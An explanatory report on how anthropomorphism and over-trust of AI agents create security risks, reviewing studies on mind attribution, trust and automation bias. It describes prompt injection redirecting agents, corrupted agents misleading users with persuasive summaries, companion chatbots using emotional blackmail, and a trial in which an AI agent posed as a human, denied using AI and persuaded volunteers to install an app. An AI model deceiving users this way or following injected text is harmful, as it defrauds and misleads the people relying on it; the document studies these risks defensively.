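# Security risks when people mistake AI agents for trustworthy or autonomous minds

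## What does it mean to mistake an AI agent for a trustworthy or autonomous mind?

An AI agent is a computer system that runs on a language model, pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor. People who use agents often treat the output as if it came from a sincere colleague or someone who cares about them. They also often assume that nobody directs what an agent does. Some of these beliefs are harmless, and some are roughly right. They matter for security because fraudsters, manipulators and careless companies can profit from them, and because many safeguards consist of a person reviewing an agent's output and deciding whether to go ahead.

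### How an agent produces text and actions

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text, and often images, video and code, then train further so that its output resembles a useful human reply. Given some text, the model computes which words or word fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process. A simple chatbot shows the user the result and stops. In an agent, other software also treats some of the output as commands. If the model produces a command to search an inbox for invoices, that software runs the search, adds the results to the model's input, and runs the model again. According to Dykstra (2026) in *Accountable partial understanding*, agents differ from ordinary software in that people may give them a goal instead of a detailed procedure, and the system then splits the goal into sub-tasks, selects tools, revises its plan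 and explains the results in ordinary language.

The user's request, the company's standing instructions and a web page that a stranger wrote all reach the model as text. A stranger can therefore plant instructions where the agent will read them, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent's explanation of its own work is generated text, and Dykstra warns that it may be incomplete or misrepresent the process that produced the result.

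Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, runs it and is responsible for it. Within the operator's limits, the agent has operational autonomy, meaning that it can choose and carry out steps without a human directing each one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for such a system, whose objectives and constraints still come from human design and use. Agents therefore do act in a functional sense, but mistakes begin when people attribute more to them than that.

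### Anthropomorphism and the ELIZA effect

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Mind attribution is the part of it that concerns mental capacities, which psychologists divide into agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (feeling, pain, pleasure). Freire and colleagues stress that crediting a system with agency does not automatically mean crediting it with experience.

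The standard historical case is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the early 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into human-machine conversation and did not intend to invent the chatbot. The program searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. For example, "You are very helpful" came back as "What makes you think I am very helpful". When ELIZA used a script that imitated a psychotherapist, some users were very hard to convince that no human was replying. Such reactions gave rise to the term "ELIZA effect", which describes people reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanism justifies.

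It is debatable whether the term "ELIZA effect" fits modern systems. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever hold that the impression of talking to a real speaker soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model, which might suggest that there is more behind it. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance could simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect. They are right that durability alone doesn't settle the question, since an impression can last because it is accurate or because nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

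### Four beliefs that people run together

"Mistaking an agent for a mind" covers at least four beliefs, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

A person may mistake an AI agent for a human. For example, a job seeker might chat with a recruiter for a week and never learn that software wrote every reply. Fraudsters have the most to gain from this mistake, because software lets one fraudster keep up many such conversations at once. Disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or reading its output, addresses this belief directly and the other mistaken beliefs only indirectly.

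People who know that a system is software may still believe that it has feelings or cares about them. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) gives the example of an exercise coach that produces the line "I believe in you! Keep going!" A user can take that for real concern, and the company that sells the product is well placed to exploit the attachment. The paper cites records of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which messages that used emotional blackmail pushed users to keep talking and pay for upgrades.

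People can believe a system is competent, well-meaning and honest even if it has no feelings. A driver may assume that a car's chatty voice assistant controls or understands the driving, and *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (2026) warns of assistants that act as if they do when they do neither. Careless design can cause this mistake without anyone intending harm. In an office, an attacker can exploit the same belief deliberately by corrupting an agent so that it misleads the user who relies on it. This is called agent-mediated deception. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, lists persuasive recommendations, explanations and assurances as ways a compromised agent can mislead users.

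Last, people may believe that a system acted without human direction. For example, a shop's agent refuses a refund and the clerk tells the customer that "the AI decided", though the manager wrote the rule a week earlier. This benefits the shop, because the customer blames the software. Often, though, a system does act partly on its own. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical "influencer" agent that writes its own sentences to convey a worldview chosen by its human creator, holding thousands of personalised exchanges with no further oversight.

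People can form any of these beliefs without being tricked by a designer. Babel and colleagues separate the qualities a system's design suggests (human likeness, agency, a lasting self) from those an observer attributes to it, and they point out that people name robot vacuum cleaners whose design suggests none of these qualities.

### What trust consists of

Researchers who study trust in AI still use a definition written for the workplace. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The definition applies to a party perceived to "act and react with volition". By this definition, trusting an AI agent in the full sense already involves crediting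 it with something like a will, which people don't need to do when they rely on a lift.

They named three grounds on which people judge someone trustworthy:

- Ability is skill within a specific domain. A company may trust a gifted analyst with the figures and still not let that analyst phone an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
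- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

The three can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a possible mentor. An expert and upright manager who isn't particularly attached to an employee may use the employee's confession of a mistake to benefit the company. A kind manager who doesn't know how the company works may wreck the employee's career while trying to help.

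Researchers now ask people the same questions about software. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant on Reddit, asks people whether the assistant has the expertise to analyse a post, whether it is honest and whether it "has my best interests in mind". People have better evidence for some of these judgements than for others. A user can judge the assistant's ability, and to some extent its honesty, by checking its summary against the post. To judge its benevolence, the user can learn little from the assistant itself and would have to look at what the operator trained and instructed it to do, what the operator earns from it, and who else can influence the text it takes in. Likewise, an agent's record of writing excellent code is no evidence of whose instructions it will follow when a stranger has hidden a command in a file.

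Over-trust means relying on a system more than its demonstrated reliability and safeguards warrant. In *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of agents that would manage people's privacy settings, over-trust often meant delegating too much. The features participants liked best, such as proactive management and reduced effort, could also cause them to lose the ability to notice an agent overstepping.

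People can also over-trust a system without seeing a mind in it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, whether or not the system seems human. For example, a driver might follow a navigation arrow down a closed road without thinking that the navigation system has a mind. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how users of agents miss risks, counts automation bias and anthropomorphism as separate contributors. Anyone who blames a particular loss on anthropomorphism has to rule out automation bias first.

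### Why talk of goals and beliefs is not always an error

It can be reasonable to speak of what an agent wants or believes. The philosopher Dennett (1971) gave the classic defence of such talk in *Intentional Systems*, where he considered how a player might predict a chess computer's moves. The player could trace its physical state (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance), but neither was practical with the best chess computers of the time. That left the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the computer has certain information and goals and expects the most rational move given them. Dennett treated the choice of stance as a practical matter that does not depend on whether the machine is conscious. The prediction is the same whether the player speaks of the computer's "beliefs" or its "information-store".

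Two recent papers defend this vocabulary as a means of prediction. *Trilemma* (2026) reports that an observer who has seen the first half of an agent's run can forecast the second half far better by attributing a goal to the agent than by doing without one. It explicitly makes no claim about mental states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps to predict what they do in decision problems.

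Attackers can exploit the limits of this method. Dennett called predictions of this kind "very precarious" because they fail when the predictor is wrong about the system's goals or information, or when its design has a weakness that the method cannot reveal. Predictions about language models are even more precarious. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than those of humans or animals, and that a change in the surrounding text easily alters them. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by using a stranger's text to give the agent a new goal, while the user still predicts its behaviour from the original one.

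Predicting what someone will do is also different from trusting them. Being able to predict a computer opponent's moves does not lead a chess player to take its advice on how to reply. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger." Employees know exactly how the boss will react, so they will not risk bringing bad news.

### When a belief about an agent is a security problem

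A belief about an agent is a security problem when it goes beyond the evidence and helps an attacker or causes a safeguard to fail. Someone who names their vacuum cleaner may well be going beyond the evidence, but this isn't a security problem because it doesn't help an attacker and no safeguard depends on it.

Suppose an accountant's company uses an approval dialog, a prompt that asks a person to permit an agent's action before it happens. The agent's summary describes a forged invoice as verified, and the accountant relies on it and clicks "approve". Both conditions hold, because the accountant had no evidence except the agent's summary and the dialog existed to catch forgeries. If a thief instead stole the accountant's password and made the payment directly, the company would lose the same sum, but the accountant's opinion of the agent would play no part in the loss.

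It is hard to show that the accountant's belief in the agent's honesty caused the loss. The accountant might have clicked out of haste, or might have accepted a plain spreadsheet just as readily. Showing the cause requires a comparison with people who saw the same invoice but did not believe the agent was honest, and an account of a fraud involving an agent does not provide that comparison.

The test also catches cases where people credit an agent with too little autonomy. A manager may assume that an agent only drafts emails when it also has permission to send them, and a safeguard can fail because of that mistake too. Dykstra describes the same gap from the attacker's side. Attackers need only a difference between what people assume a system does and what the evidence supports, or between the authority people have handed over and what they can understand in time to intervene.

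This test does not depend on whether the agent is conscious, which is fortunate because no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, conducted before today's agents existed, in which about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious and about 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a more recent survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

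Whether an agent is conscious does not settle whether it is trustworthy. Swindlers are conscious, and people may be right to rely on an agent that is not conscious for a task it has a long, well-documented record of doing accurately. The accountant has to check the invoice in either case. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how agents affect people, whether or not agents can truly form justified beliefs.

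The belief that a system cares about its user is a difficult case, because its truth may well depend on whether the system is conscious. But the user's evidence is usually affectionate text, which a model trained on human writing can produce whether or not it feels affection. The operator can also exploit the user's attachment either way. Babel and colleagues claim more than they need to when they call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" and hold that machines cannot at present have emotions. They also say in a footnote that they are agnostic about AI sentience, which is hard to reconcile with those claims. Security analysts can leave the question of consciousness open and ask only what the user had grounds to believe.

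### Why trust in a colleague does not carry over

Relying on people differs from relying on software agents because institutions have built up accountability arrangements for people over centuries, and agents do not come with them. Dykstra, a security researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, draws this distinction in response to the objection that organisations have always left much of their understanding to colleagues, contractors and vendors, whose minds they could not inspect either. Dykstra names four differences, which are easiest to see when a reviewer must approve a security fix written by either a colleague or a coding agent.

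Managers can question the colleague who signed off on the fix, and the colleague can testify, face sanctions and bear legal and professional duties. An agent's "approval" doesn't make anyone responsible unless the organisation has decided who answers for it.

Meetings, sign-offs and audits developed to match the pace at which people work. An agent can produce patches, tests and summaries in seconds or minutes, and the volume overwhelms the review meant to control it.

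To turn a colleague against their organisation, an attacker has to use social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. Organisations recognise this as an attack and train staff to resist it. To steer an AI agent, an attacker only has to influence something the agent takes in, such as a document it retrieves. Dykstra calls the agent's manipulation surface larger, easier to reach and less familiar than a colleague's.

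People signal doubt by admitting that they do not know, referring a question to a superior, or hedging in ways that their colleagues have learned to read. Current AI systems write fluently and in nearly the same tone whether or not they have a sound basis for what they write, and the confidence they express is only weakly related to their reliability.

The paper argues from concepts and worked examples and does not measure how often any of this causes harm. Its four reasons are also not equally durable. Steering looks like the strongest because it follows from how agents take in text. Responsibility and pace depend partly on the organisation, which can name an owner for each agent or limit the agent's output. It can also use calibrated friction, which means interrupting reviewers only where it matters and making their checks easy. Signals of doubt could improve as models do, and many people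 also sound surer than they are. Dykstra grants that delegating to humans is not safe either, citing insider threats and groupthink.

Given this comparison, people should not place the same confidence in an agent as in a good colleague who has earned it, but they can still use the agent. Mayer and colleagues observed that people can cooperate with someone they do not trust when outside controls keep the risk low, for instance when a manager would punish any deceit. An agent has no job or licence to lose, so its operator would need other controls, starting with limits on what the agent can do before a person has checked its work.

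## Why do people see minds in agents, and does it make them trust the output?

The usual worry about human-like AI is that human-like cues lead people to attribute a mind to a system, that attributing a mind leads them to trust it, and that trust leads them to follow its recommendations. Psychologists have good explanations for the first step. The evidence for the other two is weaker and depends heavily on whether people credit the system with intelligence or with feelings.

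### Why people detect minds so readily

People often see intentions where there are none. When Heider and Simmel showed viewers an animation of triangles and circles, the viewers described pursuit, fear and escape. Freire and colleagues trace one explanation to Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett, who were studying the origins of religion. Evolution may have left people with a tendency to detect agents too often, because overlooking a predator could kill an ancestor, while mistaking a wind-blown bush for one did little harm. This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for trust, since someone who suspects a predator becomes more careful. Something else must explain why people would take a supposed agent's advice.

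In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise and who does it most. Babel and colleagues list its three factors:

- Elicited agent knowledge is what a person already knows about minds. People know human minds best, so anything that resembles a human brings that knowledge to the fore.
- Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. It makes a mind an attractive explanation for a device that behaves unpredictably.
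- Sociality motivation is the wish for company, which should make lonely people readier to find a mind in a machine.

An AI agent plausibly triggers all three, because it writes like a person, takes steps its user did not specify, and is available at any hour.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) offers some evidence that social needs play a role. Language models played users with assigned traits and chatted with AI assistants. About 34% of the simulated users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant, and giving a user an anxious attachment style raised that share by 2 to 24 percentage points, depending on which model played the user. Because the users were simulated, the result is weaker evidence about how anxious people behave than about how models portray them.

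Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, whether or not they believe the computer has a mind. Researchers call this theory "Computers Are Social Actors". According to *Talking body*, studies in this tradition found that people viewed a computer more favourably when it was labelled a teammate, and that they preferred computers that flattered them. In the founding experiment, from 1994, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants gave the tutor an average score of 5.6 when they evaluated it on the same computer, but 4.5 when they used a different computer in another room, where they seemed to answer more frankly.

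That comparison had ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new, in which case the response to chatbots would fade too. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* replies that chatbots are still new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer.

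The replication counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds this way regardless of experience, though not decisively, since participants may have assumed that the two computers shared data and been polite to both. It is also weak evidence about today's agents, because the program's text in both experiments avoided the word "I" and any hint of emotion, which both often appear in an AI agent's output.

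### Which cues suggest a mind

Until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. Language models have changed that, but people still respond to fluent language as if it were good evidence. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

When users explain why a chatbot seemed human or not, they mostly mention how the conversation went. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries for their reasons after they had talked to a chatbot for about four minutes. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 22.5% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

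First-person speech is another cue, and developers would find it hard to remove. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection, along with replies to 100 prompts they wrote to draw out human-like language. They identified 17 human-like behaviours, such as apologies ("I apologize for the confusion"), references to thinking and expressions of enthusiasm. Even disclaimers can contain them. One response began "As an AI language model, I can understand that", which claims understanding while denying being human. The study does not test how readers react, and it can't show how common the behaviours are because half the sample was chosen for words like "I" and "you".

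Admissions of doubt may have a similar effect. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and autobiographical references all increase the impression that a language model has experiences. This is a problem for designers, who have good reason to want a system to flag its uncertainty. But *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which the same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

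Memory is a stronger cue that an agent has a mind when the agent can act on what it remembers. A participant in *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that can use tools, had once mentioned to her agent that she regretted not attending a certain school. The agent later ran on a schedule she knew about and searched the school's website. She recognized that the schedule explained why the agent was running but not its choice of what to look up, which she had not requested. She was right that nobody had directed that step, but this does not show that the agent was thinking about her.

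In controlled conditions, people rate a warmer chatbot as more human-like. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied 115 people in Los Angeles with an average age of about 21. Roughly half of them talked to versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth and competence. Ratings of human-likeness rose by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale from the least to the most warmth. Competence made no reliable difference to those ratings.

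### Why knowing that it is a machine may not stop the response

One user in *A Life of Its Own* knew that AI had no consciousness but still felt her companion was more like "a being with a soul and consciousness". Another wanted an AI partner with an independent personality and accepted that the personality might be simulated. Both had helped configure their agents and understood a good deal about how they worked.

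People may still see a mind in a system they believe has none, much as two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them the same length. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge have none, most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they type. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) adds that indirect measures of mind attribution often disagree with what people report when asked directly, and that one person may see a mind in an AI in one context and deny it in another. Technical knowledge doesn't always prevent people from seeing minds in AI. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, which Google and the scientific community rejected.

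Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that they were talking to a chatbot. When then asked for ratings, 68% called it at least somewhat human-like and 75% placed it on the "conscious" side of the scale. Almost nobody had brought up consciousness unprompted, so the question itself probably produced many of those answers, and they don't show that users secretly believe in machine minds. Users do seem to keep reacting to a chatbot as if it had a mind, even when they know it is a machine. That is a reason to doubt that a label saying "this is an AI" would be enough, since many users already know that.

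### Attributed intelligence and attributed feeling

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured both which mental states people attribute to a system and whether they act on its advice. They recruited 410 adults in the United States, matched to the census by age and gender. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answers. The advice came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Participants also rated, on a scale of 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and of 20 other mental states. The 20 ratings fell into an "intelligence" group, which covered states such as memory, knowing and planning, and an "experience" group, which covered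 states such as happiness, fear and guilt.

Participants credited ChatGPT with much more intelligence (an average of 59) than experience (12). For consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible rating and the median was 6. These results are far from the 75% in the ten-country study, although the two teams collected these data within months of each other. Both the samples and the questions differed, and changing the scale can evidently give a very different picture of public belief.

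Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice contradicted their first answer. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point on the scale (95% interval 0.15 to 0.46). Those who attributed more experience to it switched somewhat less often, though that estimate is imprecise. Consciousness ratings had a slight negative correlation with taking advice (r = −0.10), and there was strong evidence against a positive one.

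These findings contradict the simple version of the worry, that people follow a system because they think it is conscious. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional system as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts. They also note that feelings could matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health. The study tested only advice about population figures, where people have no reason to want a caring adviser.

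The study is also correlational. People who had found ChatGPT accurate in the past might both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice, without the first causing the second. To test the causal claim, researchers have to change something about the system or how they present it, and see whether trust changes.

### Experiments that change the cues

Older experiments mostly support the idea that people trust a machine more when it seems human-like. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises two of them. Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features, and Natarajan and Gombolay found that anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust in robots and compliance with them. Recent work with language models gives this idea less support.

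In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of one chatbot. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a name, varied its speed, wrote informally and expressed warmth. The least human-like had a robot emoji and a factual tone. The human-like version raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale and led people to send more messages (d = 0.25, a small effect). Participants then decided how many points out of 100 to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives. They entrusted almost the same amount to either version (d = 0.002), and further tests ruled out a difference of 0.2 or more, which would still be small.

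The researchers think this happened because the human-like design did not make the chatbot seem any more competent, intelligent or aligned with the user's goals. That explanation fits the result on advice-taking and what Kadambi and colleagues found when they asked about trust. Going from least to most competence added 2.3 points to trust on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth added 0.6. Among other participants, who met chatbots that differed in empathy, replies that showed a grasp of the user's state of mind raised trust by about half a point. Replies that seemed to share the user's feelings made the chatbot appear more human but did not raise trust. The smaller effect of warmth is still a security concern, because an attacker can make a chatbot friendly with almost no effort, and friendliness is no evidence of accuracy.

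An average effect of zero across a whole sample can also hide opposite effects in different groups of users. In Brazil, human-like design raised reported trust. In Japan, the version that looked human but did not converse warmly lowered it. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who may be more familiar with human-like machines, found the imitation inauthentic. With only about 100 people per version in each country, the study doesn't establish a cultural difference, but it gives a lead for further research.

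Researchers can also vary only how they describe the system. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 adults in the United States either no video or a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. On a seven-point scale, viewers of the companion video rated the models' emotional capacities at 2.2, compared with 1.6 in the other groups, and their cognitive capacities at 5.0, compared with 4.5. Yet they reported less trust in the output (4.3) than viewers of the tool video (4.8).

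The companion video raised attributed intelligence but not trust, which is a problem for any theory in which attributed intelligence simply produces trust. The increase may have been too small to matter, or "this is a tool for getting things done" may be a better reason to trust an answer than "this is a friend". Either way, people can apparently think a system has more of a mind without relying on it more.

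Subtler changes in wording may do very little. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave most of their 815 participants articles about AI in two versions. One used phrases such as "think" and "make decisions" to describe models, and the other replaced them with mechanical ones. The wording had little or no effect on views about job losses, loss of control, responsibility for harm, safety testing or AI's effect on society. A separate group's views did change after reading articles about the dangers of AI, so the method could detect a change. The experiment did not measure trust or mind attribution. The results suggest that journalists who write that a model "thinks" do little immediate damage, though repeated exposure over years could have a different effect.

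*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026) found a pattern closer to the traditional chain. The study showed 536 people in China a video about sleep problems with a presenter labelled as AI. A more realistic presenter with more gestures and a more personal style increased the sense that someone was present. People who felt this more strongly also rated the presenter as more credible, and those who found the presenter more credible trusted the information more. The type of presenter had no significant effect on trust beyond this indirect route. However, participants rated presence, credibility and trust together, straight after the video, so the data cannot show which came first. People who already trusted the information might have rated the presenter more generously.

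### Does trust lead people to follow the output?

In the population quiz, people who reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice on the task also took more of it (r = 0.58). This step therefore appears to be the best supported, but Colombatto and colleagues asked about trust at the end of the experiment. People who had just changed many of their answers may have concluded that they must have trusted ChatGPT.

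People's self-reports can also contradict their behaviour. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious expressed more general trust in it (r = 0.25) but were no more likely to take its advice. Frequent users of companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT than others did, but followed its advice less. Studies that measure trust only with a questionnaire, such as those by Kadambi and colleagues and Huo and colleagues, may therefore exaggerate the effect of human-like design on behaviour.

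Experiments that measure behaviour have mostly found no effect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from panels of three AI advisers. Giving the advisers a human-like appearance did not significantly change how much people relied on them in any task, although it made the advice seem more useful in a task about dating. Chen and colleagues repeated their video experiment with 604 new participants, who answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system. The companion video again raised mind attribution, but all four groups agreed with the AI's answers at about the same rate, between 74% and 77%.

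These tasks were short and low-stakes. No participant had to approve a payment or grant access to an account, and no attacker had tampered with the adviser, unlike in a study of 303 people who relied on corrupted agents. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues kept to everyday topics such as food, and they warn that the results may not hold for medical or financial advice or for emotional support in a crisis. The null results are good evidence that a name and a friendly tone don't make people believe whatever a chatbot produces, but much weaker evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

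### The rival explanation: automation bias

People may over-trust agents because of automation bias, which also leads them to over-trust satellite navigation and requires no belief in a mind. In that case, a plain, impersonal agent would be just as risky, and the remedy would be to make checking easier. If human-like cues cause the over-trust instead, designers could reduce it by removing names, emotional language and the word "I".

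Several results fit automation bias well. In the population quiz, the advice attributed to ChatGPT was correct 62.5% of the time, almost the same as participants' own first answers (62.7%), yet participants deferred to it in most disagreements. Those who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more likely to accept it, and acceptance did not fall over the 40 questions. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, participants agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen, and at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

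Neither study proves the case. The quiz gave people little feedback that could have shown them the advice was poor. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose questions that participants probably couldn't answer, and someone who doesn't know the answer may reasonably rely on the only source available. Some participants may also have held the same mistaken belief before they saw the AI's answer. Most importantly, neither study compared the AI with a plain automated display or a printed reference book.

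The link between attributed intelligence and taking advice doesn't settle the matter either. It is the best-supported link between mind attribution and trust, but it may have the least to do with minds. Someone who rates ChatGPT highly for "knowing" and "memory" may be crediting it with a mind, or may only mean that it stores a lot of information and is usually right. Both explanations predict that this person would be more likely to take its advice.

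Other observations could separate the two explanations:

- Researchers could present identical recommendations, with identical errors, through a chatty agent, an impersonal agent and a plain numerical display. If people accept the errors equally often from all three, automation bias is enough to explain the over-trust.
- They could vary the kind of request. Automation bias should make people accept readings and recommendations in the system's own field. Only a belief that the agent is loyal or caring would explain why someone keeps a secret for it or accepts its promise to delete a file.
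- They could look at what happens after a visible mistake. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's trust in human-like agents was more resistant to seeing them err. If people forgive the chatty agent and not the numerical display for the same error, human-like cues are contributing something.
- They could change people's beliefs about the system's mind and leave everything else alone, then see whether checking improves.

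Chen and colleagues came close to running that last test. They showed participants some AI answers that contradicted themselves, and participants overall agreed with 62% of these. People who had seen the video presenting language models as machines agreed with 57%, and their agreement fell significantly more from consistent to contradictory answers than it did for people who had seen no video. The machine video probably worked by explaining how the systems generate text, which gave viewers a reason to expect mistakes. It probably didn't work by making people see less of a mind, because in the first study it had not reduced the mental capacities that people attributed to language models.

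## How do fraudsters and manipulators exploit emotional trust in a machine?

In most experiments on human-like chatbots, nobody is trying to take anything from the participants. Fraudsters have more time than experimenters and a strong motive to use it. Many of their victims believe they are dealing with another person, and this kind of fraud is a large, established industry that now uses language models. Other people know they are talking to software but still confide in it or stay in the conversation when they meant to leave. In one famous case, an engineer broke his employer's rules on the software's behalf. The evidence about this second group comes mainly from experiments, where the harms are much smaller than in fraud.

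### How romance-baiting scams work

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 were senior or specialist staff, such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

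The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers send huge numbers of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number. They use the first conversations to learn a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and drop anyone who has little money or keeps expressing doubts. In the Line, they message the remaining targets constantly while playing someone attractive, self-made and good with money. One trafficking survivor played a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask about it in detail. In the Sinker, senior staff take over. The victim sees early profits and can often withdraw some real money, but invented fees and frozen accounts block later withdrawals.

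Most of the labour goes into conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line, mostly copying and adapting scripts. The paper's summary applies this percentage to scam labour in general, but the balance may differ in other divisions. Insiders from elsewhere did agree that low-level workers handle the first two stages and specialists handle the last.

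The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. None described software running the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. The researchers found these insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the 34 may not represent the industry. Still, their explanation suggests that automation will spread as models become cheaper.

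In the typical scam they described, a coerced person sends messages that a language model helped write. The victim may correctly believe that a human is sending the messages, but is mistaken about who that person is and what they want.

### A seven-day trial with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether software could build trust by itself. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was human and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were human. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

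Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished the study. They reported more trust in the AI partner than in the human partner overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The AI also scored higher on reliability, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Participants sent most of their messages to the AI partner, and one called the conversations "almost addictive". The app that the AI recommended was installed by 46% of participants, and the one that the human recommended by 18%.

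Those percentages amount to about ten people and four people. The paper reports no significance test for the difference. An exact McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results, would find it significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

The two partners also recommended different apps, using different pretexts. The AI partner's was a productivity app and the human partner's a puzzle app, and some participants may simply have had more use for a productivity app.

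The human partners were also a weak benchmark. They worked at the university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal duties. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and that many have the desperation of people in forced labour. Someone fitting conversations with strangers into a working day will probably seem less attentive than software that is always available. The trial therefore doesn't show that an AI agent would beat a professional scammer.

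The trial may understate the danger for other reasons. The participants were well educated and probably more used to digital technology than many of the people scammers target, and the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. But the trial may also overstate the danger, because the participants had agreed to talk every day, while a real target can ignore the first message, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

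An AI agent posed as a human for a week with 22 people, and almost half of them then installed software on their phones because it asked. Malicious software can get onto a phone in the same way. This is the most solid result, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with the human partners.

### Can people tell that they are talking to an AI?

Some participants became suspicious during the week, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers and believed him when he denied it. Others accepted simple excuses when the agent forgot their name or introduced itself twice. But once participants learned that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing.

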